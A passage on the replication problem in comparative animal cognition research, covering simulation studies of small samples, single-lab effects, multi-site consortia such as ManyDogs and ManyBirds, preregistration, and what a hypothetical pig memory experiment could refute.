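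Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton (2020), in *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, simulated 40,000 studies, each comparing two groups of ten animals. The studies had an 80, 50, 20 or 5 per cent chance of a significant result, with 10,000 studies at each level. When they repeated the significant studies, 60 per cent were significant again, as were close to half of those that had only just reached the threshold. They warn that the 60 per cent figure is not an estimate for the field. Large projects that repeated published studies in psychology and related fields have also found significant results around 60 per cent of the time.

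They also simulated an experiment based on a real one, in which seven rooks looked longer at pictures of impossible events than at possible ones. With one trial per condition and a small true effect, 32 per cent of the simulated experiments showed an effect in the wrong direction. With 100 trials per condition, the simulated experiments detected the same effect very reliably. Tests that remove the cues seldom allow even ten trials, so the designs best suited to the question are often the least reliable.

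Another problem is that many claims in the literature come from single laboratories that repeatedly test the same animals with similar methods, according to Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton (2021) in *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research*. They re-examined a task in which an animal has to reach round to the open end of a transparent tube to get food. Squirrel monkeys in Kyoto had a median score of 5 per cent, while those in St Andrews had a median of 60 per cent. If the Kyoto animals had belonged to another species, many readers would have taken this for a difference between species. In simulations, the false positive rate for some comparisons between groups at different sites was closer to 50 per cent than the expected 5 per cent.

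The evidence from the six pigs has the same weakness. The odds of 200 to 1 depend on each pig being independent evidence, but pigs from one farm share a farmer, a diet and a history. Four passes from one farm are therefore weaker evidence than four passes from four farms.

Preregistration addresses some of this. Researchers file their predictions, measures and analysis before they collect data, so nobody can object that they chose the measures afterwards. Emery and Clayton made that objection to the peephole experiment that Bugnyar and colleagues ran with ravens. A good preregistration for the pigs would include the direct account's prediction of 10 per cent, in a form that defenders of the account accept.

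Groups of laboratories have begun to address the problem of small samples. The ManyDogs consortium published its first study in 2023, a preregistered test of 455 dogs at 20 sites. It tested whether dogs treat a pointing hand as a message meant for them or as a simple cue. The dogs did about equally well whether or not the person first made eye contact and said the dog's name, and they followed the hand less often than earlier studies had reported. In 2025 the ManyBirds project published a study of how more than 1,400 birds from 136 species react to unfamiliar objects.

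Both projects used tasks that many sites can run quickly, but experiments on hidden food need trained birds and long waits. The 2025 attempt to repeat the jay experiment got results for the long wait from only eight birds. Halina (2021) quotes the psychologist Michael Beran on whether comparative psychology has a replication crisis: "Simply put, we do not know."

Boyle (2021) argues that when theories are as open as they are in this field, replications are often as ambiguous as the original experiments. If pigs on a second farm fail the test, they may lack the record, or a noisier yard may have caused the failure. Researchers can tell which only if they said beforehand how noise should affect the pigs' performance.

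### What a failed prediction leaves standing

If the pigs pass every test, the experimenters can reject the claim that smell, boot prints and the farmer's routine guided them. A defender of the direct view can then name another cue for the experimenters to test. If the pigs fail every test, the experimenters can reject the claim that pigs remember a single trough for an hour. The pigs may still remember it for ten minutes, or remember other pigs better than troughs.

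An experiment of this kind can refute only specific models of representation or direct perception, because the general ideas don't predict what a pig will do. Some versions of the two ideas also predict the same behaviour. For example, no arrangement of troughs would show whether what the pig retains has content in Hutto and Myin's sense.

Researchers can still compare how often each side's predictions succeed. If defenders of the direct view keep predicting that animals rely on cues that turn out not to matter, others have reason to be more skeptical of the next cue they name. The same is true of researchers who keep predicting memories that animals turn out not to have.
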